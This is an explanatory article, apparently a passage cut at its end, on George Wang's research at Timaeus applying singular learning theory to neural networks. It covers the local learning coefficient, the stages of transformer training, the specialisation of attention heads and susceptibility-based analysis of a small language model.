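# George Wang on developmental interpretability and the local learning coefficient

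## Wang's start at Timaeus and the local learning coefficient (2023)

George Wang is an AI safety researcher at Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. His published work applies singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded to describe Bayesian learning in models, including neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Wang and his colleagues have used SLT to track networks through training, to distinguish their parts and, most recently, to choose training data that will produce a desired internal structure.

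Timaeus named Wang as one of its two research assistants in its first progress update, in February 2024. His first large project there came the same month. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) credits him with leading the coding, experiments and analysis for the language model, and notes that he did part of the work through the AI Futures Fellowship. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Wang, George* lists four papers from 2024 and 2025, two with him as first author. He is also the lead author of *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026). He wrote all of these with others, and the ideas in them usually belong to a group.

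Timaeus began in October 2023. Its core team was Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, with a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. The research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

The agenda, called developmental interpretability, studies a network's structure by examining how it forms, whereas much interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer a finished network. In its launch announcement, Timaeus described the key idea as "phase transitions organize learning": important structures appear in distinct shifts, and researchers who could detect and understand those shifts might build evaluations that stop dangerous capabilities or values from developing. Timaeus also included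 the strongest criticism it knew of, that nobody could yet say how common such transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. In the comments, a reader objected that an S-shaped loss curve is weak evidence for a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The reply acknowledged that nobody had established transitions of the stricter, Bayesian kind outside toy networks, but expressed reasonable confidence that they exist.

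SLT was established mathematics, but nobody knew whether its central quantities could be estimated for networks of a realistic size. The local learning coefficient was the first of these to be seriously tested.

### What the coefficient measures

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Even a small language model has millions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network predicts its data, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce it. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose horizontal directions are the weights. A trained network sits near the bottom of a valley in this landscape.

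Valleys differ in shape. A small change to the weights raises the loss immediately in some directions but has little or no effect in others, perhaps because two weights can compensate for each other. This freedom to change the weights without much affecting the loss is called degeneracy. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a given point, so more degeneracy means a lower LLC.

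The definition works by counting nearly optimal weights. Take a local minimum $w^*$, draw a small ball around it, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. As the tolerance falls towards zero this volume shrinks according to the law

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in all the examples below, so the logarithm drops out.

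Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its loss is $w^2$. The loss stays within $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing $\epsilon$ by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. The $w^4$ loss is flatter near its minimum, so more of the nearby values of $w$ keep the loss within $\epsilon$.

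For a model with two weights and loss $u^2+v^2$, the acceptable region is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$, so the LLC is 1. A model with loss $(u+v)^2$ also has two weights, but only their sum matters, so raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The acceptable region is a strip along the line $u+v=0$. The strip's length depends on the ball and doesn't change with $\epsilon$, but its width shrinks like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for a model with a single weight.

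In a model without degeneracy, the LLC is always half the number of weights. Counting flat directions with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes a valley's curvature, does not fully correct for degeneracy. In the quartic example, the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is zero, as it would be in a perfectly flat direction, even though the loss rises away from zero. Hoogland and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the LLC, which distinguishes the two cases.

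The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of information. Halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights to within half the error. For this reason, the literature calls the LLC a measure of complexity. In Bayesian learning, if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC gets more probability.

However, "complexity" here is relative to the model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, show this with a contrived model, partly in answer to Joar Skalse, a critic of SLT. A single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 mixes two functions, giving $w^8$ times the identity function plus $(1-w^8)$ times a random lookup table. The identity function is far simpler by ordinary standards, but its LLC in this model is 1/2, compared with 1/16 for the lookup table. They suspect that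 this mismatch is less severe in real networks, because their weights act more like source code than like a mixing dial.

### Estimating it

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues, which adapts an earlier method of Watanabe's, wanders around the trained weights instead and records how much the loss rises. It needs a probability distribution to wander in, the local posterior:

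$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples. The first term favours weights with low loss. The factor $\beta$, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly it does so, and the theory recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$. The second term favours weights close to $w^*$, with a strength $\gamma$ that the experimenter chooses. The estimate is then

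$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the local posterior.

In practice, the procedure starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and runs stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step moves the weights slightly downhill on a random batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. The noise keeps the weights from settling, so over thousands of steps they move around the region where the local posterior is concentrated. The experimenter discards the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and averages the loss over the rest. Subtracting the loss at $w^*$ gives the average excess loss, and multiplying that by $n\beta$ gives the estimate of the local learning coefficient.

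The $w^2$ example shows why that last multiplication works. Without the pull towards $w^*$, the local posterior is proportional to $\exp(-n\beta w^2)$, a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The loss at the minimum is zero, so the average excess loss is the average of $w^2$, which equals this variance. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, the correct value. The same calculation for $w^4$ gives 1/4.

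With the pull restored, the estimate for $w^2$ becomes $n\beta/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. The difference is negligible when $\gamma$ is small compared with $n\beta$, but when $\gamma$ equals $2n\beta$ the estimate falls to 1/4, and a quadratic valley would be mistaken for a quartic one. The pull is still needed, because with loss $(u+v)^2$ nothing else keeps the sampler from drifting indefinitely along the flat line.

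### Testing the estimator

*The Local Learning Coefficient* first appeared as a 2023 preprint titled *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, by Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei. Wang joined the project later, as Timaeus explained in a footnote to its February 2024 update. The version published at the AISTATS conference in 2025 lists Lau, Zach Furman, Wang, Murfet and Wei as authors but does not describe their individual contributions.

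The first version checked the estimator against known values only in models with two weights. For four such models with true values of 0.17, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50, SGLD gave averages of 0.11, 0.14, 0.45 and 0.47 over ten runs. The estimates separated the more degenerate models from the less degenerate ones, but all four were too low. Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledged in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that this evidence left unclear whether the method measured the true coefficient in large networks, and they set out to check.

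They needed large networks with known answers, and found them in deep linear networks. These have many layers but no nonlinear step between them, so that the whole network does no more than multiply its input by a chain of matrices. One matrix could do the same job. The loss landscape is intricate all the same, because many different chains give the same product, and in 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of such networks. The experiments, which the later version of the joint paper took over, drew networks at random across six sizes:

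| Weights (order of magnitude) | Hidden layers | Layer widths | SGLD steps | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 thousand | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 thousand | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range, both at weights constructed to be optimal and at weights found by ordinary training. Some runs failed because the sampler became numerically unstable, and each size needed its own settings, with a step size 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest. The comparison with theory was also inexact, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, whereas the experiments measured the LLC at one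 solution picked at random. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but were not certain.

This is good evidence that size alone does not make the method fail. It is weaker evidence for networks with nonlinear layers, which include every network of practical interest. The remaining experiments on those networks are consistency checks. In a small nonlinear network, SGLD estimates agreed with those from a slower sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its own numerical errors, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. In another, the team rescaled two adjacent layers in a way that changed the weights without changing the network's function. Such rescaling does not affect the true LLC, and the estimate held steady over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only after the team adjusted the sampler by hand to suit.

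Entropy-SGD is a training method designed to seek out broad regions of low loss, so it should end at solutions with a lower LLC than standard training does. One experiment tested this with 80 training runs per method on a network of 1.9 million weights that classifies handwritten digits, and entropy-SGD's solutions did have lower estimated LLCs. The estimates for both methods were around 1,000; without degeneracy, the LLC would have been over 900,000.

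The team also varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum used to train ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and tracked the LLC through training. Lau and colleagues cautiously conclude that the LLC offers insight into how such choices "might influence the effective complexity" of a network. They also trained a two-layer language model with 3.3 million weights ten times from different random starts. The ten LLC estimates were close together and again a small fraction of the weight count. Wang led the experiments on a model of the same design for Hoogland and colleagues.

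### Two admitted weaknesses

The true LLC is unknown for nearly all these nonlinear networks. Ten similar estimates show that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it is accurate, because all ten could be off by the same factor. For ResNet18, the team could compare estimates only with one another, and only by keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs. Furman and Lau say the accuracy question for nonlinear networks "remains out of reach" until mathematicians can derive more true values. The theory is also incomplete, because *The Local Learning Coefficient* conjectures, without a proof or exact conditions on $\gamma$, that the gentle pull towards $w^*$ yields the same coefficient as the sharp-edged ball in the definition. In early 2024, Timaeus wrote of "a good chance" that the method would scale usefully to much larger nonlinear models, a hope that had some support.

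The other weakness is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum. This matters more for anyone studying how a network develops, because a network in the middle of training has rarely reached one. A researcher can still put its weights into the formula, but the result can be absurd. Suppose the loss is again $w^2$ and the sampler starts at $w=1$, with only a weak pull to hold it there. It moves to the bottom, the average loss comes out far below the starting loss, and the estimate is roughly $1/2 - n\beta$, a large negative number, even though no volume can shrink with a negative exponent. The paper's advice on negative estimates is to take smaller steps, run shorter chains or strengthen the pull. The first two risk exploring too little of the valley, and too strong a pull obscures the shape of the landscape, as in the calculation above.

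There is some evidence that the estimates remain informative away from a minimum. Furman and Lau tracked a modified version of the estimate while training deep linear networks. These networks can move past a series of saddle points, where the landscape is level but still falls away in some direction, and they learn a more complex linear map at each one. The estimate rose each time the loss dropped. Hoogland and colleagues found that they could get stable estimates throughout a transformer's training if the pull was strong enough. Stable estimates are not necessarily accurate, though, and these depend partly on the strength of the pull. Changes in the estimate over a training run, with the settings held fixed, are easier to trust than its value at any one moment.

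## Stages of training and the specialisation of attention heads (2024)

Wang's first large experiment at Timaeus relied on changes of this kind. Hoogland and colleagues saved copies of two small transformers at many points in training and estimated the LLC of each copy. They then checked whether bends in the LLC curve coincided with changes in what the models could do.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wang's part of the project was the language model, which had two attention layers of eight heads each and about three million weights. It had no feed-forward layers, which normally come between a transformer's attention layers. The team trained it for 50,000 steps to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public collection. Earlier researchers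 had found that models of this design form an induction circuit, so the team knew to look for its formation.

An induction circuit continues a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Suppose a story contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens D, urs and ley, and D appears again later. At the first urs, a previous-token head in the first layer records that the preceding token was D. At the second D, an induction head in the second layer uses this record to attend to the first urs, and raises the probability that urs comes next. The model thus uses earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

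Hoogland led the work on the second transformer, which had about 50,000 weights. Each input was a list of numerical examples that followed a hidden linear rule plus some noise, and the model had to predict the next output. The rule changed with every list, so the model could succeed only by inferring it from the examples.

### Dividing a training run into stages

The method, originally Murfet's idea, is to find plateaus in the LLC curve. The team smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. The boundaries depend on how often the team saved the model, how much it smoothed the curve and how flat a plateau had to be. Once those choices are fixed, a program finds the stages without further human judgement.

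The reason for looking at plateaus comes from Watanabe's theory. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the weights near a minimum $w^*$ have a free energy of roughly

$$F_n \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

and the learner gives most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. Take two solutions, one with a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 10. The more accurate solution gains $0.01n$ from its loss but pays $10\log n$ for its complexity. With 1,000 examples the simpler solution wins, and the balance tips at about 9,100, where the learner's probability moves abruptly from one region to the other. Training by gradient descent is a different process, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy. By that analogy, a network should pause at one solution before moving to the next, and the LLC curve should be flat during the pause.

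The language model's curve had five stages:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
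| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found; convergence |

The last column comes from separate measurements. For LM1, the team compared the model's predictions with the bigram frequencies in its training data, and the match was closest around the end of the stage. For LM2, the team set the weights that encode a token's position to zero. This made almost no difference to the model's predictions before the LM1–LM2 boundary, but increasingly damaged them afterwards. During LM3 and LM4, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token. During LM4, two second-layer heads began attending to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predictions late in a text improved relative to those near its start.

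During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal workspace, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs that the team trained from different random starts, so these stages are not an accident of one run. LM5 split further in three of the runs. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, used a second source of evidence for the stages. The team tracked the model's outputs through training, reduced them to a few dimensions and looked for sharp turns in the path. The language model's path had two, near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4.

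The regression model also had five stages. It first learned to guess zero, the best answer that ignores the examples. It then learned to use the examples, and its LLC rose by 149. Over the next two stages the LLC fell by 12.3 and then 44.1, even though the loss kept falling. Many of the weights that rescale the model's internal signals shrank to zero in this period, which would make the output insensitive to other weights and could explain part of the fall in the LLC. The model also became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Two standard Hessian measures, the total curvature and the largest curvature, did not reveal three of this model's four stage boundaries.

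The paper's claims became more modest across versions. The first version reported "discrete developmental stages". A later preprint's title used the word "drives" for the effect of degeneracy on stagewise development, whereas the title of the 2025 journal version joins the two with "and", and its abstract calls the evidence "suggestive". The journal title is more accurate, because no experiment altered the degeneracy to see whether development followed. Wang was first author of the 2024 workshop version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, which covers the language model.

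### Are the stages phase transitions?

When Timaeus launched, the objection was that people often say "phase transition" when they have seen only an S-shaped curve. Such curves arise easily, for example when a behaviour depends on the product of two weights, with loss $(1-ab)^2$. While both weights are near zero, they grow slowly, because the effect of changing one is proportional to the other. If they start equal, gradient descent in small steps makes the product $x=ab$ grow according to $dx/dt = 4x(1-x)$, which gives a smooth S. An induction circuit has much the same structure, since its previous-token heads and induction heads depend on each other.

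There are two stricter meanings. In a dynamical transition, training stays for a while near one point where the slope of the loss is zero, then moves to another. In a Bayesian transition, probability jumps between regions at a critical number of examples, as in the calculation above. Earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, had found rapid changes under both gradient descent and Bayesian inference, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

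The objection in its simplest form does not apply to the transformer results, because they do not rest on S-shaped loss curves. The language model's loss curve does not clearly show the stage boundaries, which also makes it hard to argue for dynamical transitions, since these leave plateaus in the loss in the clearest cases. The changes were not sudden either. Stage LM4 took 8,500 steps, as many as all the training before it.

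A Bayesian transition at a critical number of examples requires the new solution to have a lower loss and a higher LLC than the old one. If both are lower, the new solution is favoured at every sample size, so there is no critical number. LM3 and the two stages of falling LLC in the regression model fail this condition. The other seven stages meet it, but that alone does not make them Bayesian transitions, particularly since the LLC estimates come from weights that are probably not at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory of the stages with falling LLC is an open problem, and for LM3 they suggest little more than a possible interaction between heads.

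Later work has produced more direct evidence of a dynamical transition in another setting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a transformer learning to predict line breaks showed the signature of an escape from a saddle point, including a temporary direction of negative curvature in the loss. No comparable evidence exists for LM1 to LM5, so it is fair to call them "stages", but calling them "phase transitions" goes beyond what Wang and his colleagues found.

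Anyone using stages to watch for dangerous capabilities might also miss a behaviour that forms through many small changes, because these could average out in a curve for the whole model. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages. To see smaller ones, the team needed to measure the model's parts.

### Refining the coefficient

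*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced the refined LLC (rLLC), which narrows the original measurement in two ways. The experimenter can freeze every weight outside one component, such as an attention head, and measure how tightly the loss constrains the remaining weights. The experimenter can also compute the loss on text of a different kind from the training data. The two can be combined, in which case SGLD moves only the chosen component's weights and draws its batches from the chosen text.

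The refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the whole model. For example, with loss $(u+v)^2$, freezing either weight leaves a quadratic in the other, with an LLC of 1/2. The LLC of the two weights together is also 1/2, rather than 1.

Murfet had the original idea. Wang led the project, worked out how to calibrate the estimates and identified the new circuit described below, with some involvement from Murfet. They used the same language model design as before. Its heads have labels such as 1:6, which give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

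Hoogland led a separate classification of the 16 heads by behaviour. For each head, the team replaced the output with its average value (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Two first-layer heads attended mainly to the previous token and one to the current token, while two second-layer heads, 1:6 and 1:7, performed induction. The other eleven were multigram heads, which predict common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, as in "neither … nor".

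The rLLC curves of the heads looked similar early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads in each layer into groups that matched the behavioural types. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, tended to finish training with lower rLLCs than heads that had memorised many sequences. The behavioural classification did not use the rLLC, so its agreement with the clusters is informative, although sixteen heads is a small sample.

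On the Pile, heads 1:6 and 1:7 ended training with almost identical rLLCs. On computer code from GitHub, 1:6 had a clearly higher rLLC, which suggested that it had specialised in the repetitions common in code. To test this, the team ablated each head and read the examples on which performance fell most. Those for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 were closer to ordinary prose. This confirmed a difference between two heads that otherwise looked alike, although the confirmation rests partly on reading selected examples.

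### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues made their main discovery by computing the rLLC on text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple multigrams. The resulting values indicate how much information about simple multigrams each head in the two-layer model holds. From around LM3, these values fell in the first-layer multigram heads relative to the rLLC on ordinary text, while they rose for a time in the second layer. This was surprising because ablation suggested that the first-layer heads worked on multigrams throughout training.

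Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads were losing some memorised sequences and starting to supply information to the second layer. Three other techniques supported this.

Ablation showed that head 0:7 had changed function. At step 8,500 it was important for one set of multigrams, but by the end of training removing it mainly impaired bracket matching, which head 1:5 in the layer above specialised in.

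The team then used path patching to disrupt the connection itself, replacing the output of the first-layer multigram heads with an average only where it fed into head 1:5. On made-up sentences with nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, this increased the loss from about the time the hypothesis predicted. With a single unnested pair, it did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. By then, head 1:5 could match simple brackets without the first-layer heads, but it seems to have needed them for nested ones.

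The remaining evidence came from K-composition scores, which measure how strongly a later head depends on an earlier head's output when it determines which tokens to attend to. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose during LM4. Also during LM4, the scores between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

The path-patching result is the strongest of these because the experiment intervenes on the proposed connection, but it tested only one receiving head on one artificial kind of sentence. The case for a circuit joining all the multigram heads relies more on the K-composition scores, which show that the heads could pass information to each other but not what information they pass.

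### A test in a model of a billion parameters

George Wang and colleagues could not guarantee that their LLC values were accurate, but they had reason to believe that the order of the heads was right. In November 2026, Ji, Wei Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined whether such rankings agree with causal importance in a much larger model. They studied Pythia-1B, a public language model with 154 saved training checkpoints, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

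They first used interventions alone to find a circuit that completes nested brackets, made up of 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). Some of these 26 write information about open brackets. Removing that information reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same dimension barely changed it. They then measured the loss landscape around all 144 components, using how far a change in weights moved the predictions from those of the unchanged checkpoint rather than the ordinary loss. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of that quantity, which avoids one of the weaknesses of earlier LLC estimates.

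At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the central assumption behind the refined LLC, that a component which matters more to a task is more tightly constrained by it. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. This doesn't clearly refute the assumption, because Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on artificial strings, but a monitoring tool would have to work on natural text.

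The 0.64 also did not come from SGLD, the sampler used in Wang's experiments. In Pythia-1B, SGLD at standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull and not the loss. This is a serious problem for SGLD estimates of single components at this scale, but it does not show that the same thing happened in the three-million-parameter model, where ablation and path patching independently supported the main findings. The SGLD estimates in Pythia-1B still tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the more local measurements did.

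The results over the course of training were also mixed. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its causal effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after Ji and colleagues controlled for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they paired each component's curvature with the typical causal effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend that the components shared, so it is weak evidence of which component was acquiring a new role.

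A count of the directions in which the loss constrains a component was more specific to that component and is closer to what the LLC measures. Changes in this count correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions that were already constrained, which does not change the count. If this holds for other circuits, an LLC curve could show when a circuit first forms but miss much of its later growth.

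Their results also weaken one argument for preferring the LLC to curvature, which is that the LLC can tell quartic directions from flat ones. The quartic correction typically changed the count by only 0.032% in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. The Hessian measures that performed poorly for Hoogland and colleagues were total and largest curvature, so a count based on curvature might have done better there too.

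Measuring heads one at a time also misses their joint effect when they can replace one another, as with the two weights in $(u+v)^2$. In Pythia-1B's first layer, removing all eight heads together did far more damage than the eight single removals added together. The sum of the heads' curvatures tracked the summed effects of the single removals but not the effect of removing the whole group.

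## Susceptibilities and the picture of a language model's development (2025)

The refined LLC gives one number for each head on each kind of text. In *Structural Inference*, Garrett Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved to a finer measurement, the susceptibility, which relates each head to the prediction of a single token and can show which heads respond alike. Baker and Wang contributed equally to the paper, and the 2026 version in the ICLR proceedings adds Vinayak Pathak as an author.

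The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field. Physicists use such responses to infer a material's internal structure. In a neural network, a small change in the data distribution takes the place of the field.

### What a susceptibility measures

Let $\ell_{xy}(w)$ be the model's loss on a token $y$ after a context $x$, and $L(w)$ its average loss over all text. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in average loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. The per-token susceptibility is

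$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right],$$

where the covariance runs over weights drawn from the local posterior.

Suppose the local posterior contained only two perturbations of a head, both equally likely. The first raises the average loss by 1 and the second by 3. The token's excess loss, $\ell_{xy}-L$, is −1 under the first and +1 under the second. The loss increases average 2, the excess losses average 0, and their products, −1 and 3, average 1. The covariance is therefore 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, and the susceptibility is its negative, −1.

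In this example, the perturbation that does more damage overall also makes the token harder to predict, as we would expect if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues therefore interpret a negative susceptibility to mean that the head "expresses" the token. If the token's two values were swapped, the susceptibility would be +1, and they would say that the head suppresses the token, perhaps by favouring a different continuation.

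The same number describes a response to data. Making the token slightly more common multiplies the probability of each set of weights by roughly $\exp\{-s(\ell_{xy}-L)\}$, where $s$ is small. In the example, the head's average value becomes

$$\frac{e^{s}+3e^{-s}}{e^{s}+e^{-s}} = 2-\tanh s,$$

which starts at 2 and changes at a rate of −1, the susceptibility. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, attribute this equality to the fluctuation–dissipation theorem of statistical physics. Its practical value is that an experimenter can sample around the trained weights on the original data and calculate the response to thousands of different shifts, without retraining the model for any of them.

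This also connects susceptibilities to the refined LLC. The average of $\phi_C$, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the estimate of the component's refined LLC, so a susceptibility approximates, up to constant factors, the rate at which that estimate changes as the data shift:

$$\frac{\hat\lambda(q_{\delta h},C)-\hat\lambda(q,C)}{\delta h}.$$

Here $q$ is the original data distribution and $q_{\delta h}$ is the same distribution with the token's probability raised by $\delta h$. The match is not exact, because the refined LLC on shifted data measures the loss on those data, whereas $\phi_C$ measures it on the original data. The argument also assumes that the trained weights remain a local minimum after the shift.

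A susceptibility measures how a probability distribution around the current weights responds to a shift in data, not how training itself responds. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the framework does not test whether a response is reproducible, because it does not continue training repeatedly and compare the results. Truong made that comparison for a different intervention, a brief increase in weight decay, and found a highly reproducible response in a one-layer transformer. That finding may not hold for a shift in data, which would need to be tested separately.

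The labels "expression" and "suppression" also lack independent support. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the change in loss after ablation for two heads and two datasets, and found almost no correlation. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and the direct effect of a head's output on the probability of each token. They reasonably take the first result as evidence that susceptibilities carry new information, but the interpretation of the sign still rests mainly on the definition.

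### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model from the earlier work. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and built a matrix for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In this approach, which they call structural inference, tokens that stand out on a component suggest a pattern in the data, and heads that contribute to it suggest a structure in the model.

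The first component accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. All the heads contributed to it about equally. Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets tended to have high susceptibilities, while spaces and the beginnings of words tended to have low ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects the model having learned to divide text into words.

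Part of the agreement between heads may come from the formula. In practice, the average of $\phi_C$ times the token's excess loss comes from samples in which only the head's weights vary, but the average excess loss alone comes from samples in which all the weights vary, so it is the same for every head. If varying all the weights raises a token's loss unusually much, the token will therefore have a higher susceptibility for every head, whether or not any of them suppresses it.

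This explanation fits the second component less well, because that component contrasts different heads. It had positive values for the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads, and negative values for the other eleven. It also separated tokens in repeated sequences from word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads tend to suppress them.

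The same grouping appeared in all four training runs, although different heads filled the roles. The induction heads were 1:6 and 1:7 in the first run but 1:1 and 1:3 in the fourth. PCA used no information about these roles, so the agreement is good evidence that susceptibilities can recover a real circuit. However, the team knew which circuit to look for. Without that knowledge, they could easily have dismissed the component that revealed it, which accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second.

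A third component was related to closing brackets. It included three heads that ablation had already linked to closing brackets, as well as head 1:4, whose role was unclear. Baker and colleagues consider this match weaker.

Individual susceptibilities depended on how a token was used as well as which token it was. In scientific papers, the token "to" had positive values for head 0:0 when it was an ordinary word and negative values when it was part of a typesetting command.

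### Watching the structure form

*Structural Inference* mostly examined the finished model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the same measurements to follow the model's development. The title refers to a method from biology in which researchers trace how an organism forms by comparing gene activity across its cells. Here, tokens take the place of cells and their susceptibilities take the place of gene activity.

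The team took copies of the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, roughly the ends of stages LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, including emails, patents and computer code, for a total of 260,000. For every token they computed 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and rescaled the values so that every head had the same spread. They used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and plotted the result in two dimensions. They coloured each point by type, such as word ending, number, bracket or repeated sequence.

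The points form a long, thin body, which Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent". It is long because the first principal component dominates the data, accounting for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. A token's position along the body largely reflects its average susceptibility across all the heads. As the first component's share fell slightly, differences between heads accounted for more of the variance, and the body became thicker.

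The colours were mixed at step 900 and still looked scrambled across most of the body at step 9,000. By step 17,500 the colours had separated into bands, with repeated sequences along one side and word endings along the other. The induction circuit forms during this period. Among the repeated sequences alone, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

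The averages for each type of token show the change without relying on the picture. The susceptibilities of repeated sequences began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and then rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Earlier measurements of the connections between heads had also shown a gradual increase from about step 2,000. The similar timing of the circuit's formation helps to validate the new method but adds little to what the team already knew about induction.

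### The spacing fin

The picture also contained a new structure, a flap of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) that Wang and colleagues named the "spacing fin". These tokens had separated from the main body by step 9,000. They had rejoined it at one end by step 17,500 and at the other by the end of training.

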